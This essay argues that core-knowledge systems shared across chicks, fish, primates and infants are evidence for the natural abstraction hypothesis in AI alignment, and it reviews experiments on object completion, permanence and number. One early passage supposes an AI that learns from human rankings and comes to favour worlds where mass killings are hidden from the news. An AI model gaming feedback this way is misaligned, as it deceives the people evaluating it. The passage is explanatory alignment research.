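# Core knowledge across species as evidence for natural abstractions

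## The argument and the terms it uses

Developmental psychologists use the term "core knowledge" for a small set of early-developing mental systems, each with its own limits, that represent objects, number, agents and places. Human infants have these systems before they can speak, and newborn chicks, fish, monkeys and apes appear to have at least some of them. The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from research on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) serve human ends. The hypothesis is that compact summaries of the world are possible, that humans use them, and that many kinds of learner will come to use the same ones.

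If the hypothesis is right, we would expect chicks and children to agree, since both learn about the same world. But they also have a common ancestor, and both may simply have kept what it had. Which explanation is right affects what we should expect of machines. A computer program shares no ancestor with a chick, so inheritance gives no reason to think that the program will divide the world into objects and agents, though the structure of the world might.

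### Core knowledge

The fullest account is *What Babies Know* (2022), by the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. She counts six systems but is more tentative about the last three than the first three.

| System | What it represents | A characteristic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Distances and directions of the surfaces that bound the ground | Leaves out colours, smells and movable things |
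| Objects | Solid, connected, lasting bodies that move only on contact | Follows about three at once |
| Number | The approximate size of a set of things or events | Precision depends on the ratio between two sets |
| Forms | Shapes and uses of living things that grow, chiefly plants | The least studied of the six |
| Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently towards goals | At birth, does not separate human bodies from those of other species |
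| Social beings | Beings that share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds | At birth, does not separate human faces from those of other animals |

The number of proposed core systems has changed over the years. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, proposed four (objects, agents, number and geometry) and a possible fifth for telling one's own social group from others. Susan Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, agrees that infants start with some concepts as well as with sensations, but the book she summarises there has chapters on only three core domains (object, number and agency). Those three are on every list, and the argument relies on them. The evidence about places is at least as rich, but people seldom value a distance or a direction for its own sake.

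In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that the features of a core system are linked. A system that first appeared in a very remote ancestor was passed on to descendants with different habitats and bodies, so it could last only if its content was general enough to serve them all. The concept of an object, for example, covers both cars and grapes. A system that old must also run without interference from newer parts of the brain, which would explain why it works automatically and outside awareness. This account is partly speculation about evolution, and Spelke uses it mainly to suggest where to look for other core systems. Her claim that core concepts are abstract because they are old bears directly on the argument below.

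To judge whether a rat and a child share a system, rather than having different systems that give the same answers, Kinzler and Spelke look for signature limits, the characteristic bounds and failures that a system shows across tasks, ages, species and cultures. An odd failure is better evidence than a success, because there are many ways to get a right answer. Disoriented rats in a rectangular room search for food at the right distance and direction from the walls, but ignore the one white wall that would let them distinguish the corners. Spelke and Linda Hermer found that toddlers make the same mistake. Nothing in the task forces this mistake, so rats and toddlers that make it probably have something in common internally. The inference is weaker for limits that any economical system would have, which may include errors that grow with the size of a quantity.

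Core knowledge also differs from what people say when asked. The object system represents lifeless things as changing their motion only when something touches them. Yet, as Spelke points out, adults believe and tell their children that the earth goes round the sun, which does not touch it. Similarly, many adults who had lost their bearings in a bare room said they were guessing which of four corners held a hidden object, but they searched only the corners consistent with the room's geometry. Spelke therefore places core knowledge between perception and belief. It is automatic like perception, but like belief it concerns things that the senses don't deliver, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched or the intention behind a movement.

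### Latent variables and the things people value

A woman at her desk hears a key turn in the lock, steps in the hall and the click of a kettle. She concludes that her flatmate is home, which explains why the sounds came together and helps her predict what she will hear next. A statistician would call the flatmate's presence a latent variable, meaning a quantity or thing that a mind or model does not observe directly but posits to explain what it does observe. Most of what people talk about is latent in this sense. Eyes take in light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people from it.

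The contents of core knowledge fit the description well. Spelke takes up a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare the infant's object system to a video game's physics engine, the part of the program that uses each object's size, rough shape, mass, position and motion to work out where everything will be a moment later. Such a model can predict where a ball will come out from behind a screen. It can also be run backwards, using Bayesian inference (the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence), to infer what nobody can see directly, such as the ball's weight or its position while hidden. Whether infants' brains do this is an open question, but the proposal puts the psychologists' findings into the same terms as claims about artificial learners. Without shared terms, it would be hard to compare a chick with a computer program.

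John Wentworth took the step from latent variables to values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to be well. Seeing the friend smile or believing that the friend is well isn't enough, because the smile or the belief may be false. Wentworth also gives the example of a person who went missing ten years ago. Someone can hope that this person is living happily and never find out, but the hope is still about the person rather than a picture or report of them.

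Wentworth works the idea out for an idealised agent. The agent has a model of the world with variables X, most of them latent, and a utility function u(X) that scores each state of those variables. It cannot see X in full, so it chooses the actions that maximise E[u(X)], the utility it expects given its model and its evidence. This estimate can differ from the real score, u(X). Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People rank a world low when its pictures show mass graves. The AI may then come to favour worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news, which raises people's estimates of u(X) without raising u(X) itself.

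More pictures would not fix this, because u takes its inputs from the human model. If the AI adopts that model, it also adopts the model's errors, including any variables that correspond to nothing (Wentworth imagines a person who values the happiness of ghosts). If the AI uses a better model of its own, the inputs to u may not exist there, in which case it could not learn u. So an AI can serve human values only if it has variables that match the human ones or can translate between the two sets.

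Real people do not strictly maximise expected utility, and Wentworth uses the agent only as a stand-in for them. The point about the friend holds without that assumption. But it shows only that matching variables are necessary. They are far from sufficient, since a good swindler also knows exactly what his victims care about.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, at least some of the matching variables should turn up without anyone putting them there. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits it into three sub-claims:

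- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear illustrates the first sub-claim: it contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth uses a gas to show why such summaries might exist regardless of who is observing. In his example, balls bounce around a box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about where they started grows with each collision, until their early positions no longer help predict their later ones. Only the quantities that the system conserves remain useful: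 the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. An observer's choice to keep only these three numbers is therefore not arbitrary, because chaos has wiped out the other information. In later work, Wentworth and David Lorell look for exact conditions of this sort using "natural latents", which are latent variables that account for all the dependence between parts of the data and that a learner can recover from each part alone.

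The sub-claims can fail separately. The world might allow compact summaries that people do not use. People and machines might share summaries because the machines learned from people, in which case the third sub-claim would look true for a reason that has little to do with the first. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He treats convergence as partly mathematical, and thinks theorems should eventually settle it for given kinds of learner. His plan for testing all three used simulated physical systems and models trained on them. It did not include animals, although he mentioned biological systems among those whose concepts one might want to translate.

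### The five premises

Put together, the two bodies of work suggest the following argument.

1. The same core knowledge systems appear in very different species and in very different human groups.
2. These systems arose more than once, in separate lineages.
3. The structure of the world explains this better than the likeness of the learners does.
4. Artificial learners find the same variables.
5. Human values take these variables, or others built from them, as their inputs.

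If all five hold, there is good reason to expect that a machine that learns about the world will have the variables that human values are about, or the components needed to form them. Its designers could then define goals in terms of those variables, but they would still have to make the machine pursue those goals.

The argument needs animals even though researchers can look inside machines directly, because each kind of evidence has a weakness that the other lacks. Today's large AI models learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so a model that has a concept of an agent may have copied it. A newly hatched chick can't have copied the concept from those sources, but it shares a long evolutionary history with humans, which the model does not. If chicks and models both shared a concept with humans, this would be harder to attribute to copying or common ancestry than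 if only one of them did, provided that premises 2 and 3 are true.

We found no published statement of the whole argument. The closest is a May 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which covers objects, arithmetic, agents and concepts of goodness, and mentions animal brains alongside vision models and video codecs. It doesn't include any of the experiments on core knowledge. The argument therefore has to be assembled from the literatures on core knowledge and natural abstractions, and some of their claims don't fit together.

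Premise 1 comes from psychologists, namely Spelke, Carey and the many researchers who ran the experiments on animals and infants. They are less help with premise 2. Spelke holds that the systems emerged in ancestors common to many animals, from humans to birds and fish, which is close to the opposite of what the argument needs. Her evidence adds to the problem, because she supports the claim that humans and animals have the same systems partly by pointing to homologous brain systems, meaning ones inherited from a common ancestor. The stronger the case that two species have the very same system, the more that system looks inherited. Support for premise 2 has to come instead from lineages that evolved similar abilities with different brains.

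Premises 3 and 4 come from the AI side. The claim that the world explains the agreement comes from Wentworth's hypothesis, while *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out the rival view, that learners reach the same abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures. Few people work on natural abstractions as such (Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates between one and ten full-time researchers), but premise 4 can draw on a wider body of work about how neural networks represent their data. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few studies found that stronger models had more similar representations than weaker ones, a pattern that a 2021 paper named the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. This is encouraging, but models' representations can resemble one another without resembling those of a chick or a child, and a general measure of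 similarity does not show whether the shared variables are objects and agents or something that no animal has a use for.

Premise 5 draws on both sides. Wentworth claims that values are functions of latent variables. Kinzler and Spelke link values to these variables in particular by placing the core systems "at the foundation of all our beliefs and values", and Spelke makes the agent and social systems the core of commonsense ethics. But "foundation" is vague. Carey holds that conceptual development includes qualitative changes, in which children acquire concepts that their starting systems could not express. If a concept such as fairness or consent is one of these, a learner could share every core variable with human beings and still lack the variable that matters. Premise 5 therefore has to include the words "or others built from them", and those words need a separate argument.

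## Objects: what chicks, fish, primates and infants expect of hidden things

The object system uses a stricter notion of an object than everyday English does. An object must have a boundary (boundedness), hold together when it moves (cohesion), travel along an unbroken path (continuity) and keep other things out of the space it fills (solidity). A cup has all four properties, but a heap of sand lacks cohesion because it comes apart when someone puts a hand through it.

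Nearly all the tests hide something, because an animal with a thing in full view can respond to what it sees. Dealing with hidden things takes at least three abilities, which are easy to confuse. One is to complete a shape that is partly out of sight, which psychologists call amodal completion. *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception* (Nanay, 2018) gives the example of a cat behind a picket fence, which we see as a whole cat and not as a row of separate strips. A second is to expect that a thing wholly out of sight still exists and is in a particular place, which psychologists call object permanence. A third is to expect hidden things to be solid, so that a ball rolling behind a screen will stop at a wall behind the same screen.

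An animal could have one of these without the others. A few rules about how edges meet, applied to the visible image, might be enough to complete the cat. Permanence requires a record of an object that is out of sight, and solidity requires that record plus a rule about how two objects can interact. Premise 1 is that different species share the whole system, so an animal that completes shapes has shown only the least demanding part of it.

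### Completing a partly hidden shape

Chicks suit these tests because they imprint, which means they quickly become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. The object is normally the hen, but it can be a piece of cardboard. An experimenter can therefore offer a chick two objects and see which one it treats as its companion, without training it or rewarding it with food.

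In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) gave each of 152 chicks a red cardboard triangle. The chicks had come from the hatchery in closed, dark boxes, and each lived alone with its triangle in a plain cage until the third day. Each chick then spent six minutes in a test cage with a different figure at either end, while the experimenters timed how long it stayed near each figure.

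One group of chicks had to choose between the whole triangle and a triangle with a strip missing from its middle. They preferred the whole one, but they might only have liked the larger area of red. So another group saw the missing strip placed above the broken triangle, and they still preferred the whole one. The most important group saw no whole triangle. One end of the cage had a triangle with a black bar across its middle, and the other had the broken triangle with an identical bar next to it, so the two figures had equal areas of red and black. The chicks went to the one that a person would see as a triangle behind a bar. They did so again when the other figure had half a bar on each side of the gap, which made its outline just as compact.

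A second experiment, with 59 chicks, reversed the procedure. Chicks raised with a partly covered triangle chose a whole one over a broken one, while chicks raised with a broken triangle chose the broken one. The chicks in the first experiment never had a chance to see their triangle pass behind anything, so it's hard to see how they could have learned to complete it.

The preferences were modest, though. For each group in the first experiment, dividing the t statistic by the square root of the group's size gives a standardised effect (Cohen's d, the average preference divided by the spread between animals) of about 0.4. If preferences follow a bell curve, about one chick in three would lean the other way. The result also depends on which eye the chick uses. Vallortigara (2004) found in *Hemispheric differences in the recognition of partly occluded objects* that, with crosses instead of triangles,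 chicks using both eyes or only the left one chose the complete cross, while chicks using only the right eye showed no such clear pattern. The left eye sends signals mainly to the right half of a chick's brain, which seems to process a scene as a whole, while the left half seems to focus more on separate features.

Pigeons at first appeared unable to complete partly hidden shapes. Regolin and Vallortigara describe an experiment from 1980 in which pigeons trained on a triangle pecked more at a triangle with a piece cut off than at one partly hidden behind something. Later pigeons in the same laboratory, trained to recognise Charlie Brown, also responded to pictures of him with his parts in the wrong places. Other experimenters have since found conditions under which pigeons do complete hidden shapes, so a bird's failure may reflect what the experimenter taught it to look for.

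Human infants pass a similar test, but they use different evidence. In *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds an object with its top and bottom visible and its middle hidden behind something nearer. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw either one complete object or two pieces with a gap where the nearer thing had been. Slater (1996) describes a version with a rod, in which the infants regained interest when shown the two pieces but not when shown the complete rod. Presumably, they had seen the partly hidden rod as a single rod.

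This worked only if the two visible ends had moved together. With a stationary object, the infants seemed undecided between one thing and two. *Gestalt relations and object perception* reports that young infants do not seem to use matching colour and texture, aligned edges or a regular overall shape to judge whether a partly hidden object is one thing. But Regolin and Vallortigara's triangles did not move during the test, so their chicks must have relied on the sort of cue the infants ignored. Chicks and infants both treat a partly hidden thing as whole, but they don't show the same signature limits, which weakens the case for a shared system.

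#### Why newborns seemed to lag behind chicks

Human newborns did even worse in the early studies, responding only to the surfaces they could see, as if the rod were two separate pieces. A three-day-old chick was apparently ahead of a three-month-old child, so one could conclude that humans have to learn an ability that chicks have from the start.

However, human newborns see movement poorly, unlike newly hatched chicks. If infants complete the rod only when they see its ends move together, newborns who cannot detect that movement will not complete it. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, avoided this problem by using stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears in one position and then in another with no gradual movement in between. Newborns can detect this kind of motion, and with it, infants with an average age of 72 hours perceived a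 connected object. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, found further evidence of completion in newborns. The effect disappeared when they removed the object covering part of the rod, and newborns in a control condition had no prior preference for either test display.

*Development of Perceptual Completion in Infancy* compares two accounts of how the ability develops. On the core-principles account, infants complete hidden shapes as soon as they can discriminate motion, while constructivists think this is only one of several things infants need. The newborn results favour the core-principles account, because newborns completed shapes as soon as the experimenters supplied motion they could see. The results don't rule out some very early learning, because a three-day-old has already spent hours looking at the world. Researchers can't raise human babies in the dark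 to test this, which is largely why they need chicks.

#### Fish, mammals and a simpler explanation

Sovrano and Bisazza (2008), in *Recognition of partly occluded objects by fish*, tested male redtail splitfins, a small Mexican fish. Each fish had to leave a bare white tank through one of two doors to reach food, plants and company. The correct door was marked by a complete orange disc for five fish and by a disc with a piece missing for four. Once a fish reached 70% correct, the experimenters locked both doors and showed it two incomplete discs, each with a green hexagon. In one picture the hexagon fitted exactly against the missing part, so that people see a whole disc behind it. In the other there was a small gap between the hexagon and the disc. Fish trained to choose the complete disc chose the first picture, and fish trained to choose the incomplete disc chose the second. Eight other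 fish passed the reverse test, in which they learned with the hexagons and then chose between plain discs.

In *Visual discrimination and amodal completion in zebrafish* (2022), Sovrano, Vicidomini and colleagues repeated the first test with eight zebrafish and got the same result. Only two of nine zebrafish learned to tell a disc from a cross in the tank used for the completion test, yet all eight fish in the later experiment learned to tell a complete disc from an incomplete one. Success at completion therefore doesn't imply that a fish is good at telling shapes apart in general.

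Among mammals, Sovrano and Bisazza list positive studies of mice, squirrel monkeys, macaques, baboons and chimpanzees. The chimpanzee evidence is thin. *Pacman in the sky with shadows* describes a study of one adult female who had learned to match rectangles to a sample, and who consistently chose the undivided rectangle when a large object covered the middle of the sample. Completion has also been reported in cuttlefish, which are invertebrates. *Visual Equivalence and Amodal Completion in Cuttlefish* acknowledges that the animals may have recognised particular body parts of their prey, since their performance depended on which half was hidden. Reef fish that defend their territory against broken-up reflections of themselves in an array of mirrors may likewise be recognising particular body parts.

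A disc has no body parts, but the disc and triangle results also have a simpler explanation. In all of these chick and fish experiments, the figure that counts as broken has a gap through which the background is visible, and the figure that counts as whole does not. An animal that had learned only whether its figure has a gap would choose correctly, without representing anything behind the bar or the hexagon. Regolin and Vallortigara's test with half a bar on each side doesn't rule this out, because the background was visible there too.

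Four-month-olds took the rod for one object only when its ends moved together. If they had only been noticing gaps, they should have responded the same way when the rod was still, because the two test displays were the same. They must therefore have been doing more than noticing gaps. The chick and fish experiments found no comparable failure that would distinguish noticing gaps from representing hidden surfaces, so the evidence that these animals represent hidden surfaces is weaker than the number of positive studies suggests.

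### Expecting a hidden thing to persist

Experimenters testing object permanence hide the whole object, so subjects can't rely on a rule about visible gaps. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who began this line of research, concluded that infants have no object permanence until eight or nine months, because younger ones fail to search for things they have seen someone hide. Later experimenters made reaching easier, for example by turning out the lights, or measured how long infants looked. They found signs of object permanence within the first few months.

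Chicks are easier to test because they can walk to where they think an object is. In *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) put two-day-old chicks in a corridor. The chicks could see a small red object they had imprinted on, but to reach it they had to turn away and lose sight of it. In another study, five-day-old chicks that had learned to look for their object behind one screen could find it when it went behind one of two screens.

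Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, used violation of expectation, a method from infant psychology that compares responses to a possible event and a matched impossible one. An eight-day-old chick watched its object go behind a screen. The experimenters secretly removed the object, then lowered the screen. The chicks looked at the empty space about a fifth longer than they did when they had seen the object leave, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). When an object appeared where none should have been, the chicks looked no longer than usual, although they seemed to use the left eye more, as birds do with novel things. Human infants show a similar asymmetry, looking longer when a thing has vanished than when one has appeared from nowhere. The shared asymmetry could count as a shared signature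 limit if the effect in chicks were stronger.

#### Raising chicks where permanence is false

None of this shows whether experience can change the expectation. In the natural world, a chick that learned object permanence would behave like one that hatched with it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke (2024), separated these possibilities by controlled rearing, which means raising an animal from birth or hatching in surroundings where the experimenter controls everything it sees.

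The chicks hatched in darkness, and people wearing night-vision goggles carried them to separate chambers. Two facing walls of each chamber were computer monitors that showed a moving virtual object. The chambers contained no real objects, and the food was grain because a heap of grain does not keep a rigid, bounded shape.

In Experiment 1, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that nothing ever covered. It moved to the opposite monitor every two hours, so they did see it turn up in a new place, but they never saw one thing pass behind another. From the fifth day, a chick could start a trial by walking up to the object. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of it, and one of two things happened:

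- In an object movement trial, the object went behind one of the screens.
- In an invisible displacement trial, a screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back with the object still behind it. The chick never saw the object itself change place.

The object stayed out of sight for two minutes while a camera recorded where the chick went. The chicks spent more time at the correct screen in both kinds of trial, with effect sizes of d = 2.31 for object movement and d = 1.45 for invisible displacement. These effects are several times as large as those for partly hidden triangles, although averaging over hundreds of trials per chick also reduces the spread between chicks, which raises d. In the first minute, all eight chicks favoured the correct screen after object movement, and seven of the eight after invisible displacement. The preference was weak in the second minute.

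Experiment 2 gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens came down. The other four grew up in an unnatural world, where the object was always behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any possible path. Both worlds were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events in four days. In the tests that followed, the screens never came down, so the chicks could not learn from the tests which world they were in.

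Chicks from both the natural and the unnatural world went to the screen where the object had disappeared. If the chicks from the unnatural world had learned from what they saw, they should have gone to the opposite screen. The effect sizes over the full two minutes were d = 2.00 for the unnatural world and d = 2.29 for the natural one. In the first minute, all eight chicks preferred the screen where the object had disappeared.

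Each group had only four chicks, but each chick was tested an average of 1,661 times, so there is little doubt about what these particular chicks preferred. Whether other chicks would do the same is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the average preference after unnatural rearing, calculated from the t statistic, runs from about a fifth of the observed preference to almost twice it. So thousands of contrary events did not reverse the chicks' behaviour, but they may have had some effect. Wood and colleagues come close to ruling this out when they call the behaviour of the two groups nearly identical. In the first minute the effect size was 5.59 after natural rearing and 2.48 after unnatural rearing. With so few chicks, this difference could be due to chance or to a real weakening of the preference.

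It is also unclear whether the chicks believed that their hidden companion still existed. A chick that simply stays near the place where its companion vanished would pass every object movement trial and would go to the same screen in both worlds. A chick that stays near whatever last covered its companion would also pass the invisible displacement trials. Such a habit would be useful to a chick whose mother has walked behind a bush, and it need not involve any such belief.

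*Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes an experiment that is harder to explain in this way. Chicks that had never seen one thing hide another watched their object disappear, and could then search for it behind screens of different sizes. They favoured screens large enough to hide it, which requires remembering something about the object's size after it has gone. Together the two experiments make a reasonable case for object permanence in chicks, and a stronger one than either makes alone.

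#### What experience does change

According to Wood and colleagues, earlier controlled-rearing experiments showed that chicks raised with an object that jumps about in plain view later do worse on permanence tasks. Chicks also seem to need to see objects move smoothly and slowly to learn to recognise them. So visible breaks in an object's path weaken the expectation of permanence, but the hidden breaks in Experiment 2 did not overturn it.

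Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching. The retina of an unhatched chick produces spontaneous waves of activity, and each wave is a connected patch that travels along an unbroken path, much as an object does. Connections between brain cells strengthen according to the timing of the cells' activity, which favours patterns that persist from one moment to the next. The waves could therefore give the brain practice with objects before it has seen any, and a critical period (a stage of development after which a brain circuit stops changing easily) could then fix the result. Mammals have the same waves and the same rule for strengthening connections, so the explanation could also apply to human infants. It is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not alter anything before hatching.

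Whatever the mechanism, the chicks from the unnatural world did not get their expectation by summarising the events around them, because those events contradicted it. This matters to the argument about natural abstractions because, if the structure of the world explains why chicks and people agree about hidden objects, it must have acted mainly on the chicks' ancestors. That raises the question of whether evolution counts as a form of learning.

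Some birds have passed harder tests of object permanence than chicks have so far. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, lists parrots, magpies, jays and crows among the birds that pass advanced tests, in some cases up to the sixth and last stage of Piaget's scale, which includes tracking an object through movements the bird cannot see. Pigeons, however, seem to lose interest in food once it is behind an opaque screen, though they may need a different test here too.

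### Keeping solid things apart

Solidity is the hardest of the three abilities to test on its own. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, then placed a box in its way. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been, than when it stopped at the box. To be surprised by this, an infant has to expect both that the hidden box is still there and that the screen can't pass through it. Passing the test is therefore evidence of both abilities, but if infants fail, we can't tell which one they lack. Critics objected that infants might simply prefer to watch the longer movement.

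The evidence for infants no longer depends on the drawbridge experiment. Versace and Vallortigara cite work showing that babies a few months old reason about the height, size and solidity of objects. But they note that babies of that age have had time to learn, and that studies of infants alone cannot separate early learning from knowledge that takes time to mature. Studies of chicks could. The test in which chicks choose between large and small screens comes close, but it tests whether they understand that one object can block the view of another. A chick could choose correctly without understanding that one solid object can't pass through another.

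Older children and monkeys sometimes search for a dropped object as if it had fallen through a solid wall. Bruce Hood dropped a ball into an opaque tube that curved sideways and ended above a box. Two-year-olds often looked in a different box, directly below where he had let go. He and his colleagues later found that cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, make the same mistake with food.

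The shared mistake looks like a signature limit of a common system, but monkeys and toddlers could each have learned it separately, since both have spent their lives watching unsupported things fall straight down. The mistake also raises a problem for the infant studies. If babies expect solid things to stop one another, it is odd that two-year-olds ignore this when they search. Looking longer at an impossible event may require a weaker expectation than choosing where to search, so an early expectation could be real but too weak to guide a toddler's search.

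The table summarizes the results for all three abilities. "Not reviewed" means that the studies above do not address the question, though others may.

| Species or group | Completes a partly hidden shape | Expects a hidden thing to persist | Expects solid things not to pass through each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human newborns | Yes, with stroboscopic motion | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Human infants and toddlers | Yes at four months, if the ends move together | Yes, within the first few months | Yes in looking tests; two-year-olds often fail the tube test |
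| Domestic chicks | Probably, even without motion | Yes, in search tests; weak evidence from looking | Not reviewed; they take account of size |
| Other birds | Yes in several species; pigeons only in some tests | Yes in crows, jays and parrots; doubtful in pigeons | Not reviewed |
| Monkeys and apes | Yes; one chimpanzee tested in the study above | Not reviewed | Tamarins fail the tube test; otherwise not reviewed |
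| Redtail splitfin and zebrafish | Probably | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Cuttlefish | Possibly | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |

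## Number: small exact sets and approximate quantities

A chick tracking three hidden companions has some information about their number, even if it has no concept of three. Some apparent arithmetic in young animals may therefore come from the object system. To find out how much, researchers distinguish two nonverbal ways of handling quantity from each other and from counting.

The object-tracking system opens a separate mental record, called an object file, for each thing it follows. It is exact but holds only three or four records at once. Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin (2017), in *A strategy to improve arithmetical performance in four day-old domestic chicks*, point out that this system is not specific to number and represents it only implicitly. Nothing in the system stands for "three", but an animal could still find the larger of two small sets by pairing off their records until one set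 ran out.

The approximate number system represents the number of items in a set as a single rough value. It has no fixed upper limit, but its error grows in proportion to the size of the set, so ten items are easy to tell from twenty but hard to tell from eleven.

A person who counts gives each item one word from a fixed list and takes the last word as the total. Counting lets a person tell 80 dots from 81, which neither of the wordless systems can do. None of the experiments below tests for counting in this sense.

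### How accuracy depends on ratio

The standard model treats an estimate of a set as a random draw from a bell curve. For a set of n items, the curve is centred on n and has a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the Weber fraction. Someone comparing two sets makes one draw for each and picks the set with the larger draw. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w√(n₁² + n₂²). The probability of picking the larger set is therefore

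P = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If w is 0.2, then for 8 against 16 the difference is 8 and the standard deviation is 0.2 × √320, or about 3.58. Dividing gives z = 2.24, so P is about 0.99. For 16 against 32, the difference and the standard deviation both double, so P stays the same; for a given w, it depends only on the ratio between the sets. For 8 against 10, the difference is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.56, so P falls to about 0.78.

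*Ontogeny of Numerical Abilities in Fish* (Bisazza, Piffer and colleagues, 2010) collects the closest ratios that people of different ages seem able to tell apart. These ratios give a rough Weber fraction for each age if we put them into the formula and assume that people are right 75% of the time at their closest ratio.

| Age | Closest ratio | Implied Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1:3 | 0.94 |
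| Six months | 1:2 | 0.66 |
| Ten months | 2:3 | 0.41 |
| Six years | 5:6 | 0.19 |
| Adult | 9:10 | 0.11 |

The values for infants are the least certain, because infant experiments usually compare looking times rather than score answers as right or wrong. The newborn figure comes from a study in which two-day-olds appeared to match quantities they heard with quantities they saw. Versace and Vallortigara list several other studies that found numerical abilities in newborns.

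Monkeys' accuracy follows a similar pattern. *Lateralized mechanisms for encoding of object* (Rugani, Rosa Salva and Regolin, 2014) describes a task in which college students and rhesus monkeys saw two sets of dots in sequence, then chose between the correct total and a wrong one. Both groups were faster and more accurate when the two totals were further apart, and both did worse when the totals were larger but differed by the same amount. The formula predicts both effects, but they are only weak evidence that students and monkeys have the same system, since any economical system might make errors that grow with quantity.

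### Where small and large numbers come apart

The formula predicts that 4 against 12 is easier than 2 against 3, whatever the value of w, because the ratio is larger. This helps to separate the two systems, since an animal that passes 2 against 3 but fails 4 against 12 must be using something other than the approximate number system.

Bisazza and colleagues gave one-day-old guppies a choice between two groups of other guppies, testing 20 fish on each comparison. Guppies can swim and feed themselves from birth, and a guppy alone in a strange tank tends to join the larger of two shoals. The newborns spent more time near three fish than near two, but they had no preference between four and eight, or even between four and twelve. In a second experiment, newborns told one from two, two from three and three from four, but not four from five or five from six.

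Infants and monkeys make similar mistakes when choosing between amounts of food. Twelve-month-olds choose the larger number of crackers when the choice is 1 against 2 or 2 against 3, but they fail at 3 against 6. *Rudiments of mind* (Vallortigara, Regolin and colleagues) describes a 2000 experiment in which Hauser, Carey and Hauser let rhesus monkeys watch an experimenter put pieces of apple into two boxes. The monkeys went to the box with more pieces when the choice was 1 against 2, 2 against 3, 3 against 4 or 3 against 5, but they failed at 4 against 8 and 3 against 8. Failing to choose eight pieces over three is the sort of odd mistake that Kinzler and Spelke look for as a signature limit.

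However, the species match only partially. Newborn guppies chose eight fish over three, and five over two, although the larger shoal in each pair exceeded the supposed limit. Chicks choose four objects over two, but twelve-month-old infants fail to do so in a comparable test. If all these animals have the same object-tracking system, something else must explain why infants and monkeys fail when one set is too large for it, but guppies and chicks do not.

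The same species can also fail a comparison in one experiment and pass it in another. Rhesus monkeys failed at 4 against 8 with pieces of apple but succeeded with lemons. In some experiments with infants, monkeys and human adults, ratio affected performance for small numbers as much as for large ones, which suggests one system rather than two. Supporters of the two-system theory usually reply that an animal can represent a small set with either system, depending on the situation. This may well be true, but it allows the theory to fit almost any result unless they can predict which system a situation will engage.

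Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin discuss a proposal that seeing things one at a time engages object tracking, while seeing a whole group engages approximate number. Newborn guppies do not fit this proposal well, because they saw whole shoals at once and still showed the small-number pattern. However, this could be because their approximate system was not yet working.

#### When guppies begin to tell large shoals apart

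Bisazza and colleagues studied how the large-number ability develops by raising some guppies in large groups and others in pairs, so that a fish in a pair never saw more than one other fish at a time. They tested fish of different ages with a choice between shoals of four and eight. One-day-olds from both conditions had no preference. At 20 days, only fish from groups chose the larger shoal, but at 40 days fish from pairs chose it too.

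Bisazza and colleagues conclude that the ability depends on both maturation and social experience, but their statistics support this less clearly. If the preference for the larger shoal changed with age or rearing, the analysis should have found an interaction between them, but it found no statistically significant one. Finding a significant preference in one group but not in another is not enough to show that the groups differ. The contrast between small and large numbers at birth is better supported, because a direct comparison found that the newborns' preference was stronger for 2 against 3 than for 4 against 8 or 4 against 12.

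The fish raised in pairs chose eight fish over four at 40 days, although they had never seen a shoal before the test. They therefore did not need practice with large groups to acquire the ability, even if practice would have sped this up.

### Addition and subtraction behind screens

Human infants seem to keep a running total of hidden objects. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a Mickey Mouse doll, hid it behind a screen and then visibly added a second doll. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer at one doll or three than at two. In a later version, experimenters secretly swapped Elmo dolls for Ernie dolls. The infants did not seem to react to the swap, but they still looked longer at the wrong number of dolls.

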